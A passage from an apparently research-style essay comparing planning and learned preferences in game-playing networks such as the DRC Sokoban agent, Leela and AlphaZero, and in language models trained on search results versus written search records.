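Every training level measured 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. The recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the output layers can't, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the policy output in their 2024 experiments with small probes. These chose the same action as the original output 77.9 percent of the time. On a public collection of puzzles, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 levels that were no larger than the training levels and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. On a simple zigzag course, it succeeded at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at anything larger, regardless of how much computing time it had.

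The later study found that the numbers representing a route shrink as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and another type of level at 40 by 40. Larger multipliers could trap the plan in a loop. Since strengthening the planning process restored success, the original failures probably came from a lack of skill rather than a change of aim. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, were skilled but still missed the coin.

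### A proxy for the shortest route

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested what determines which route the network chooses. They placed two partial routes for the same box in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter one.

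The network thus seems to choose the route that connects first, or most strongly, over the one that loses less reward. The six extra pushes alone would lose 0.6 points. In ordinary play, routes grow at a limited speed, so the shortest usually connects first. Connecting first is therefore a proxy for being short, and choosing by it usually loses little reward. The test covered only one level and used an artificial starting memory, so it doesn't show how often the proxy leads to bad choices in practice.

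They consider the agent a mesa-optimiser because it has an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward. They regard the numbers in the path channels as that value function. In 2024 they had reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. The two conclusions are largely compatible, because routes compete inside the network on their strength rather than on an estimate of the return each would bring.

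### How this compares with Leela

The DRC's plans can cover dozens of steps, while Leela's look-ahead fades after about three of the player's own moves. This difference is not evidence that model-free training produces deeper planning, because Sokoban has no opponent and a push moves only one box by one square, which makes a long route easier to represent than a long sequence of chess moves.

In both networks, information about future moves affects the current move. The Leela experiments mostly disrupted this information and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. The DRC experiments also inserted a different plan, which the agent then carried out to the end of the level. That result is stronger evidence that the plan controls the agent's actions.

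Researchers have not shown that either Leela or the DRC contains a part that scores possible outcomes and passes the scores to whatever chooses the move. Leela's value output misses wins that its look-ahead has partly found. The DRC's value output probably just counts the squares on its planned routes, and the strength of a route both represents the plan and determines whether the network chooses that route. Walls eliminate impossible routes, which is different from rejecting a possible route because its result is worth little. A devaluation test could mark some targets as worthless during training, changing the marked targets from level to level, and then check whether the network stops planning routes to a target once it is marked.

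Leela and the DRC differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to attribute anything to the training method. Leela processes each position in a single pass, whereas the DRC can keep working on a plan from one move to the next. They also had different amounts of training, and Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles chosen to reveal look-ahead. Recurrence, at least, isn't needed for a plan to form. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent network on Sokoban without search, and a probe predicted its future box movements about as accurately as the DRC's. The non-recurrent network's plans improved from layer to layer within one pass.

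A better comparison would be to train the DRC architecture on Sokoban twice, once with a policy gradient and once on search targets. Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks to imitate an expert policy, but compared only how well networks of different sizes predicted the expert's choices. Researchers could also apply the Sokoban probes to MuZero's distilled policy for the game, although MuZero's network differs from the DRC in more than its training targets.

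The DRC shows that a network can learn to plan without planning targets. Search targets might still produce planning sooner, or tie it more closely to the value of outcomes. A search that rated the 7-square and 13-square routes accurately could include the 0.6-point difference between them in its target, while a network trained by policy gradient would have to learn that difference from returns that vary by 10 points or more. A network trained on search targets might therefore learn to prefer the shorter route even when the longer one connects first.

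## Preferences that show in actual play

The Sokoban agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route lowers its total reward. AlphaZero's reward in chess depends only on the result, so a checkmate in five moves earns the same reward as one in a hundred. A program may dawdle in a won position because its reward doesn't depend on speed. If it throws the win away, it has learned something wrong about which moves win. People watching the games can easily confuse the two, but only throwing the win away is a mistake under the reward used to train the program.

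### Won positions

Leela was known for playing aimlessly in endgames it was winning. Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an example in May 2020 to the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. Leela was White against Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won from move 40. At move 128, Stockfish calculated that White could force checkmate in seven moves. Leela promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen at move 135, let Black take its knight at move 143, and finally gave checkmate at move 192.

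Brausch wrote that Leela often gave pieces away like this and played well only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. Under that rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In his game, checkmate came on the 49th move after Black took the knight. A king and rook never need more than 16 moves to checkmate a lone king.

The search target helps explain how this can happen. If every move is certain to win, every q is the same and the target equals the prior, so training doesn't change the policy network's tendencies among winning moves, however odd they are. Small errors in the value network can also create preferences. Suppose two winning moves have equal priors, and the value network rates them at 0.99 and 0.97 when both should be 1. After 800 simulations with c = 1, the target is about 0.63 for the first move and 0.37 for the second,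 so training teaches the policy network to clearly prefer the first, even though both earn the same reward.

If Leela loses a knight on the way to a win, that doesn't show a preference for long games or against keeping knights. Only a few of the winning moves in a typical position keep all the material and also bring checkmate closer, so a player who chooses among winning moves without considering material or speed will often lose a piece and take longer to win.

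The change in play near the fifty-move limit is more informative. Delay doesn't affect the result until it threatens to turn the win into a draw, and according to Brausch, Leela stopped delaying at that point. Outcome pursuit predicts this change, at least in the full system, whose search can follow a line of play as far as the draw. An experimenter could test the distilled policy in a similar way, because AlphaZero's chess network takes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move as an input. The test would present the same won position with counts of 0 and 45. A policy that pursues the win should favour direct winning moves more strongly at 45, although the network could also have learned this as a separate habit for high counts.

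Go programs that learn only from wins and losses show a similar indifference to points. Gwern cited this indifference in his argument with Turner, and Liu and Wang designed QZero's reward to prevent it. A program has no reason to choose the move that wins by more if every move is certain to win, but it has a reason to give up points for a safer move if the result is still slightly in doubt. It might give up points in either case, and someone watching would see the same thing. Suppose one move wins 99 percent of the time by half a point, and another wins 97 percent of the time by 20 points. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the moves are worth 0.98 and 0.94, so the program should choose the first.

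### A bonus for shorter wins

A contributor to the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* suspected that Leela was slow to finish won games because its search gave every winning line the same value. The proposed fix was to break ties with a bonus for shorter wins, perhaps a thousandth of a point.

Leela's developers adopted a similar idea in v0.25, the version after the one Brausch used. It added support for a "moves left head", a third network output that predicts how much longer the game will last (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). The search can use this prediction to choose a shorter route to a win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a move can receive a bonus of up to 0.03 for making a win shorter or a loss longer, but only if the absolute value of its Q is above 0.80. A Q of 0.80 corresponds to an advantage of about 2.7 pawns by the conversion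 formula in the 2020 release.

The bonus can do more than break ties. Turning 3 percent of games from wins into draws lowers a move's value by 0.03, so the program would accept that much extra risk for the full bonus. The developers still used the feature in the season 26 final of TCEC, a championship for chess programs. Leela Chess Zero's published settings for that match include a slope of 0.0027. If the bonus grows by that amount for each ply (one player's move) saved, it reaches its maximum at about 11 plies.

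Brian Richardson, a forum user, wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* that the new output didn't seem to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. If he is right, Leela was already winning most of these endgames, and its search lacked only a preference for faster wins. But this is his impression, and he gave no measurements.

The developers also hoped to apply the bonus in training games, so that the network would learn to avoid aimless moves even when the search wasn't using the prediction. The reward for winning would stay the same, but the search would prefer shorter wins, and the policy would learn this preference by imitating the search. The release notes list this only as a potential use. One could test whether the preference survives distillation by training one network with the bonus and one without, then comparing how long their distilled policies take to win.

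### Endgames with known answers

To find real mistakes, researchers need positions whose correct result they know. Chess endgame tablebases provide these by listing the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela on the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, including kings. It counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win therefore counts as correct, so a reward that ignores speed can't explain the mistakes.

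The tests used an early network, taken after 60 updates from random play, and a strong one from much later in the same training run. Each played both without search and with 400 simulations per move. The totals below combine the results for the six four-piece endings, which contain about 20.6 million positions.

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
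| Early | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong | None | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

In these endings, the strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the early network from the same run made with it, so enough training can make a distilled policy better than an earlier search. Search still removed 98.5 percent of the mistakes the strong network made on its own.

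The mistakes were unevenly spread. With search, 423 of the 714 came from endings where each side has a king and a pawn. With queen against rook, only 3.4 percent of positions are draws, and the strong network without search erred in about 2 percent of those draws, a much higher rate than in the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to the decisive result, and found that smaller groups tended to have higher error rates. They suggest counting how often each group occurs in Leela's training games, since the number of positions in the tablebase is only a rough guide to that.

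Their case studies show how search can correct or introduce a mistake. In one position, the policy gave slightly more probability to a queen move that draws (10.7 percent) than to one that wins (9.7 percent). The value network rated the position at 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

In another position, the policy ranked a winning pawn move first, but the value network rated a king move that only draws higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, its tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and the pawn move's value jumped. Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations onwards. In a third position, the policy and the value network were both wrong, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to find a winning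 move.

These cases fit both sides of the dispute between Gwern and Turner, because the search follows the learned value until it is deep enough to find the real result. Four-piece endings are a favourable case for Gwern because the game is nearly over.

### Right moves beside wrong values

Haque and colleagues scored only moves and left the value network's accuracy to later work. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) checked both the policy and value outputs in games small enough to solve. They began with tic-tac-toe, where they could compare AlphaZero's predictions with the true result of every legal position.

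With 25 simulations per move, AlphaZero soon played tic-tac-toe perfectly. Yet its value network had a squared error above 3 in about 4 percent of positions. The maximum is 4, for predicting a certain loss in a won position or a certain win in a lost one. In some positions, the policy picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Errors were largest in positions rarely or never reached in training. The average error when generalising was 1.44, whereas always predicting a draw would give an error of at most 1.

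The full system could still play perfectly because tic-tac-toe is so short that even 25 simulations can reach many finished games. If we judged AlphaZero's preferences by the value network alone, we would conclude that it avoids some positions it can win. Leela's forgotten puzzles showed the reverse, because the policy missed the winning move while the value output rated the position that move led to highly.

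*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen's 2023 dissertation, added a test in which AlphaZero replayed the same games without search, using moves drawn from its policy network. Its performance dropped considerably. Grupen calls search a "crutch" that prevents the policy from learning to generalise.

The drop doesn't establish that. The program sampled its moves from the policy's probabilities, so even a policy that always ranked the best move first would sometimes blunder. If it gave losing moves a total probability of 5 percent on each of four turns, it would make at least one losing move in about 19 percent of games. Grupen also had no comparable network trained without search, and such a network might have generalised just as badly.

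Grupen and colleagues proposed a two-part remedy. During training, the program sometimes chooses its move by looking one move ahead with the value network instead of using the visit counts. This leads it into positions that the value network misjudges, and the results can then correct the network. The program also rotates or reflects each position, or swaps the players' pieces, and adds the version whose estimated value differs most from the original's to the training data.

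In tic-tac-toe, the remedy cut the share of very large value errors to 0.6 percent and the generalisation error to 0.64. It also made the policy network much stronger without search, though still not perfect. The researchers then tested two larger games, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and Connect Four. To find difficult positions, they made trained AlphaZero programs play their lowest-rated move at every turn and collected the late positions where the value error was above 1.

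| Game | Positions collected | Value error, AlphaZero | Value error, with remedy | Policy–value divergence, AlphaZero | Policy–value divergence, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The averages come from positions chosen because AlphaZero was wrong about them, so they are little evidence of its accuracy in ordinary games. But three separately trained programs misjudged the 4×4 positions, so the errors were not accidents of one training run.

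The divergence is less clear evidence than the value errors that the two outputs conflict. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a second set of probabilities, calculated by applying the softmax function to the value of the position after each move. Because values run only from −1 to 1, these probabilities are always fairly spread out. If one of four moves wins and the other three lose, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 0.71. A perfect policy gives it 1, so the divergence is 0.34 even though neither output is wrong. A version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions had no very large value errors but a higher divergence than the ordinary version. Grupen and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy, but the way the divergence is calculated may explain it.

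### Strong play that gives up a win

In Connect Four, players drop discs into the columns of a grid and try to get four in a row, and the player who goes first can always win. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of a perfect solver. In 60 games of self-play by trained programs, AlphaZero chose a move the solver considered best 78.5 percent of the time and played no game perfectly. It usually first departed from the solver's choices on the first or second move. From random positions, the rate fell to 59 percent (33 of 56).

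Some of these departures may not be mistakes under AlphaZero's reward, which is the same for fast and slow wins. The solver gives faster wins a higher score, so a win on the 11th disc scores about 16 and one on the 31st scores about 6. A comparison with the solver's highest-scoring moves would therefore count a slower win as a miss.

AlphaZero does give up winning positions. In 814 positions from these games, the solver judged that the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player still won 117 times, which could happen only if the opponent misplayed a winning position.

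The value network also learns from such games to predict results between players who share the same weaknesses. If a player often wins from a theoretically lost position because the opponent never finds the right reply, a high estimate for that position is correct for those games. Against a stronger opponent, the same estimate would lead the program to seek out a lost position.

Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, where speed does not affect the solver's evaluations. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. In any winning position, the right moves are those that leave the opponent in a losing one.

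In the sample games that Kong and colleagues examined, AlphaZero found a correct move on 9×9 and 10×10 boards every time one existed. On rectangular boards, only 60.9 percent of its moves were correct at 9×10 and 47.4 percent at 10×11. Its opening move was a mistake in all 60 games on each of these boards, and its play became consistently correct only late in the game, when few squares remained.

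On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then answering each move in one with the same move in the other. No such rule works for other rectangles. The reward is the same on all boards, so AlphaZero's failures on rectangles come from what it learned and aren't evidence that it preferred a different result there.

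To see whether better targets would help, Kong and colleagues added a loss that trains the policy towards the solver's moves, leaving the search and the value targets unchanged. AlphaZero then played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 board and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. In Connect Four, its agreement with the solver rose to 84.9 percent, but it still played no perfect games. The same kind of network could therefore learn to play Chomp much better than it had from the search's targets. But even the program that played perfectly from the start of a 10×11 game chose correctly in only 29 of 35 random positions on that board, so playing familiar lines perfectly didn't mean it had learned the whole game.

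### Which positions a network learns well

These failures in unfamiliar positions have a common cause in how unevenly training covers a game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred in AlphaZero's games. In Connect Four and another board game, Pentago, the counts followed Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the nth most common position is proportional to

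1/n^α

with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1 and a training run contains a million different positions, the 100 most common account for 36 percent of all visits, while the rarest half million share less than 5 percent. The pattern comes mainly from the branching of the game, since random play produces it too.

In Connect Four, the value network's error rose steadily as positions became rarer. This is surprising because rarer positions tend to come later in the game, where a conventional solver finds the right answer much faster. A position's frequency therefore seems to affect the error more than its difficulty does. An experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), which Neumann and Gros cite, supports this. Chess networks trained on annotated human games solved puzzles better when training sampled all positions equally often instead of in proportion to how often people reached them.

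Larger networks had lower errors in Connect Four. In Checkers and the board game Oware, however, playing strength rose with size up to a point and then fell. In both games, players capture pieces until the board is almost empty. Many games therefore end in the same few positions, which become some of the most frequent in training. In Oware, larger networks were better at predicting results from late positions but worse at predicting them from early ones. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse as training continued.

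Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the network forgets early positions more easily because their values keep changing as the program improves, while late positions have settled results that give it a fixed target. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. Forgetting early positions hurts playing strength more than forgetting late ones would, because search can work out most late positions without the network but relies on it in the opening.

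A program can therefore play endgames as if winning were its only aim, even if a mistaken preference determines its opening moves. The full system looks more focused on winning than the networks inside it, especially in endgames, where its aim is easiest to check. Game records would be more useful for studying those networks if they listed the policy's first choice and the value estimate beside each move the full system played.

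## Copying the result of a search and copying the search itself, in language models

AlphaZero's policy network learns which moves a search preferred, but not the lines of play behind that preference. A language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can learn from the steps of a search as well. A program can write out the search as text, including the options it tried, what they led to and where it turned back, and the model can learn to produce similar text. Here, result copying means training on the move or solution that a search found, and record copying means training on the written search.

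### One puzzle written both ways

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One of its examples uses the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44, with a target of 18.

A language model trained to copy the result of a search learns to write three steps that reach the target of 18: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A model trained to copy the search itself learns from the record of a search that tries five first steps and then five ways of continuing from each. The record lists 30 partial combinations, including 74 − 44 = 30 followed by 36 − 24 = 12. The search later returns to this combination, calculates 30 − 12 = 18, compares the result with the target and stops.

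Suppose the target changes to 42. The record copier could follow the same search until it reaches 30 and 12, then add them. A network that repeated the stored first step, 74 + 24 = 98, would fail, because no combination of 98, 36 and 44 makes 42. A record copier evaluates its options as it acts, so it can choose steps that suit a new goal stated in its input.

A network trained only on the results of searches can still learn to take different steps for different goals. Gandhi and colleagues made this possible by giving both of their networks the target and training them on many targets. But the network trained on results has to work out internally where a first step will lead, whereas the one trained on records of the search can write down the step and its result, then turn back. If the input doesn't state the goal, as with AlphaZero's policy network, a network trained on results has only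 the choice it learned in training.

### Learning from searches that often fail

Networks had imitated search procedures before *Stream of Search*. Gandhi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Yang and colleagues. At about the same time as Gandhi's group, Lehnert and colleagues were training networks on records of A*, a path-finding algorithm. *Stream of Search* differed in using records of many search strategies and testing whether a language model could improve on them.

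The two networks had 250 million parameters each and trained on 500,000 problems. One trained on a correct solution to every problem, and the other trained on records of searches, only 57 percent of which reached the target. Even so, the network trained on search records solved 51.3 percent of new problems, compared with 25.7 percent for the network trained on solutions.

The researchers also kept a tenth of the target numbers out of training. The record copier solved 49.0 percent of problems with these unseen targets, so it had not simply learned a separate habit for each target. This test resembles the earlier proposal to give a chess policy a draw value it had not trained on, but it is a mild test because the unseen targets were in the same range as the training targets and the goal was always to reach the stated number.

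The records include the search's checks of results against the target, but not the estimates that guided it. One of these estimates favours combinations that leave numbers with a sum close to the target. This proxy can mislead. For example, 98 and 80 add up to 178, far from a target of 18, but 98 − 80 solves the puzzle. The states visited by the model trained to copy the records overlapped most with those of a search using this estimate, so the model seems to have learned some of the proxy along with the check for success.

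Gandhi and colleagues then trained the network that copied search records further, using two separate methods. The first repeatedly selected the network's successful records and trained on them, which is a form of expert iteration with selection in place of tree search. It raised accuracy to 55.6 percent. The second used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on correctness and length, and raised accuracy to 56.5 percent. Both resulting networks also visited more of the states favoured by another estimate, based on the target's factors. Further training can therefore change the proxies that guide a copied search while its stated goal stays the same.

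### The same computing budget for both

A network trained to copy the search itself writes far more text per problem than one trained to copy only the result, so comparing single attempts favours it. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of network the same amount of computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. The network that copied only results could use this to make many attempts, and a separate program checked whether any of them was correct. It did better in Countdown, while the network that copied the search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which need a much deeper search.

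The network trained on records of the search also reproduced the search's weaknesses. In Countdown, it tended to make more mistakes on the problems where the search had made more, and it solved many of the same problems. Larger networks did no better, apparently because the search had solved only 57 percent of the problems in the records. When the researchers left one step of the search out of the records, so the network had to work it out internally, it performed about as well as the network trained to copy only the results.

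Reinforcement learning removed much of this limit. Qin and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score better than the others. The model trained to copy the search record then solved nearly 70 percent of problems, and its search differed more from the original. The model trained to copy only the result raised its first-attempt success rate to a little over 40 percent, but its attempts became less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

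The result copier relies on a separate program to recognise a correct attempt, while the record copier checks its results against the target in the text it generates. If the target changed, the checking program would also need to be given the new target.

### Search outside and inside the model

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on text descriptions of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960 (chess with varied starting positions). The model learned to list moves with each move's chance of winning, as estimated by existing game programs (Stockfish for chess).

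In external search, an ordinary MCTS program calls the model for move probabilities and values. In chess, the model also tracks the position and recognises the end of the game. Its estimated rating was 2,923 Elo without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings come from games against Stockfish, and the model was too slow to play at the speed for which Stockfish's ratings were calculated.

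In internal search, the model writes out the search itself in one response. It lists candidate moves, follows some of them, passes the values back by the minimax rule and chooses a move. Schultz and colleagues trained the model on trees up to three moves deep, with values from game programs such as Stockfish. It played better when asked for a larger tree, and it wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. In one position, its immediate evaluation favoured a move to d6, but after looking one move further it found a capture on g6, the only winning move.

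This model copies records, but nothing in its training would make it follow a new goal. Its input specifies the game and the size of the tree, but not the value of a draw. Under the Armageddon scoring described earlier, it would probably write a tree containing the old values and pass them back to the root correctly. Countdown training avoids this problem because the target varies and appears in the input.

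The copied search also did not favor finishing games. The training records did not include the quickest wins, so the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions, as Leela did. Schultz and colleagues therefore stopped these test games once either side had an advantage of at least 12 pawns. For play without a written search, they also trained the model to name the move Stockfish would choose, which taught it to finish won games.

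### Teaching a language model from a game search

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues tested whether search results from board games could improve a language model's general reasoning. They trained a MuZero-like program on each of four small games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. Each program then ran 50 simulations per position to produce training data.

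One method keeps the chosen move from each search, along with at most one alternative and at most one reply by the opponent. It replays these moves under the rules and describes them in words. It uses visit counts and values to help decide what to include, but leaves them out of the text. In a Connect Four example, the text states that column 4 is preferred to column 7 and that a reply in column 1 does not end the game. Because the text gives the preference and a consequence but not the calculation behind the preference, the method is closer to copying the result of the search than to copying the search itself.

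In their main method, the model wrote its own answer while a frozen copy that could see the description gave probabilities for each next token. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, rather than teaching the model to reproduce the text directly. A fifth of the examples were instead questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

A control used the same method, but with moves from a simple rule-based program that did not search. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and win rates in 15 games outside the main training set.

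| Model | Maths: before | Maths: rule-based moves | Maths: search | Games won: before | Games won: rule-based moves | Games won: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

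For the smallest model, the control accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in games. Most of the improvement therefore did not require search. The remaining 2.7 points in mathematics are weak evidence, since the training runs used a single random seed. The game results are also hard to interpret, because the smallest model's average score after search training, with draws counted as half, was 39.9 percent, below its win rate of 45 percent. This is impossible if both figures cover the same games with the same weights.

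Training directly on the written descriptions worked less well. It raised the smallest model's mathematics score to 30.3 and its win rate to 20 percent. In the 8B model with written reasoning, it cut the win rate from 53.7 to 16.4 percent and the share of legal moves from 100 to 30.6 percent.

Molfetta and colleagues also trained on 50 games made by varying the rules of five base games. Some variants reverse whether the last player to move wins or loses, much like the reversed Hex game, and the model receives the rules in its input. The smallest model improved with this training, scoring 39.2 in mathematics and an average of 42.4 percent in the held-out games. These averages don't show whether it changed its moves when a rule reversed the winner, but researchers could use the same games to test this.

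### Whether written look-ahead determines the move

A model can write out a search without using it to choose a move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied this in reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, and another language model extracted a search tree from each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning.

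Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the moves from the trees. For every model they analysed, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that passed values back from the whole tree. They also deleted parts of the reasoning in three models and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns. Restoring only the discussion of the move and its immediate consequences cut that share to less than 5 percent, and also restoring the deeper lines lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

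The written reasoning therefore affected the choice, but the deeper look-ahead in it barely did. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly. They did not select models trained on search records, so the result may not apply to models that learned to copy such records. In Countdown, the solution has to appear in the search record, which ties the answer to the written search. In Schultz and colleagues' chess model, the final move comes after the tree, and researchers could delete parts of the tree to test whether it affects the move.

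Molfetta and colleagues compared their trained model's moves with the results of a fresh search. The model won more often when it chose moves that the search rated highly and preferred. This does not show that the model chose those moves by comparing alternatives, because good moves win games however a model finds them.

### How widely developers use tree search

Several recent projects use search to generate training examples for reasoning models. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) used MCTS to produce about 30,000 reasoning texts from 1,500 questions about images, as a starting point for reinforcement learning. With ordinary prompting, even a large model looked at only two or three regions of an image and never backtracked. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) also builds its examples with MCTS. When it detects an error, it returns to an earlier step and prompts another model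 to reflect on the error.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains models on correct solutions combined with examples of when to turn back, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) writes out A\* searches for logic problems in ordinary language. A Countdown search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 that Gandhi and colleagues' networks could handle. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that *Stream of Search* kept its records short by using guided searches, which solved fewer problems.

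Developers can also train strong reasoning models without tree search. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that GRPO does this, and that DeepSeek reported difficulty using MCTS to improve R1 repeatedly. It attributes part of the trouble with MCTS to visit counts. When two branches express the same idea in different words, the search counts them separately and explores both. The paper proposes a learned count that related branches share.

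Tree search is still used for reasoning models, often to create a starting set of examples, but it isn't necessary. These papers don't establish how many commercial models use it, and a model's output doesn't settle whether its developers used it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that R1 and OpenAI's o1 often return to earlier points in their reasoning, but a model can learn to do this without copying search records.

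### Testing the goals of a record copier

None of these studies measured what a model comes to value when it is trained on the results or records of a search. They measured accuracy, playing strength and similarity to the original search. The unseen Countdown targets come closest to a test of goals, but the input always stated the target and the test included no competing proxy.

Researchers could interrupt a Countdown record, replace the target wherever it appears and let the network continue. If the record already contained 30 and 12 and the new target were 42, a network that used the target to evaluate its options should return to those numbers and add them. Researchers could also look for a preference that the instructions do not supply by training a network on single targets and then offering it two, either of which would count as success. A network that had learned the search's proxy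 might tend to choose the target closer to the sum of its numbers, even when the other was easier to reach.
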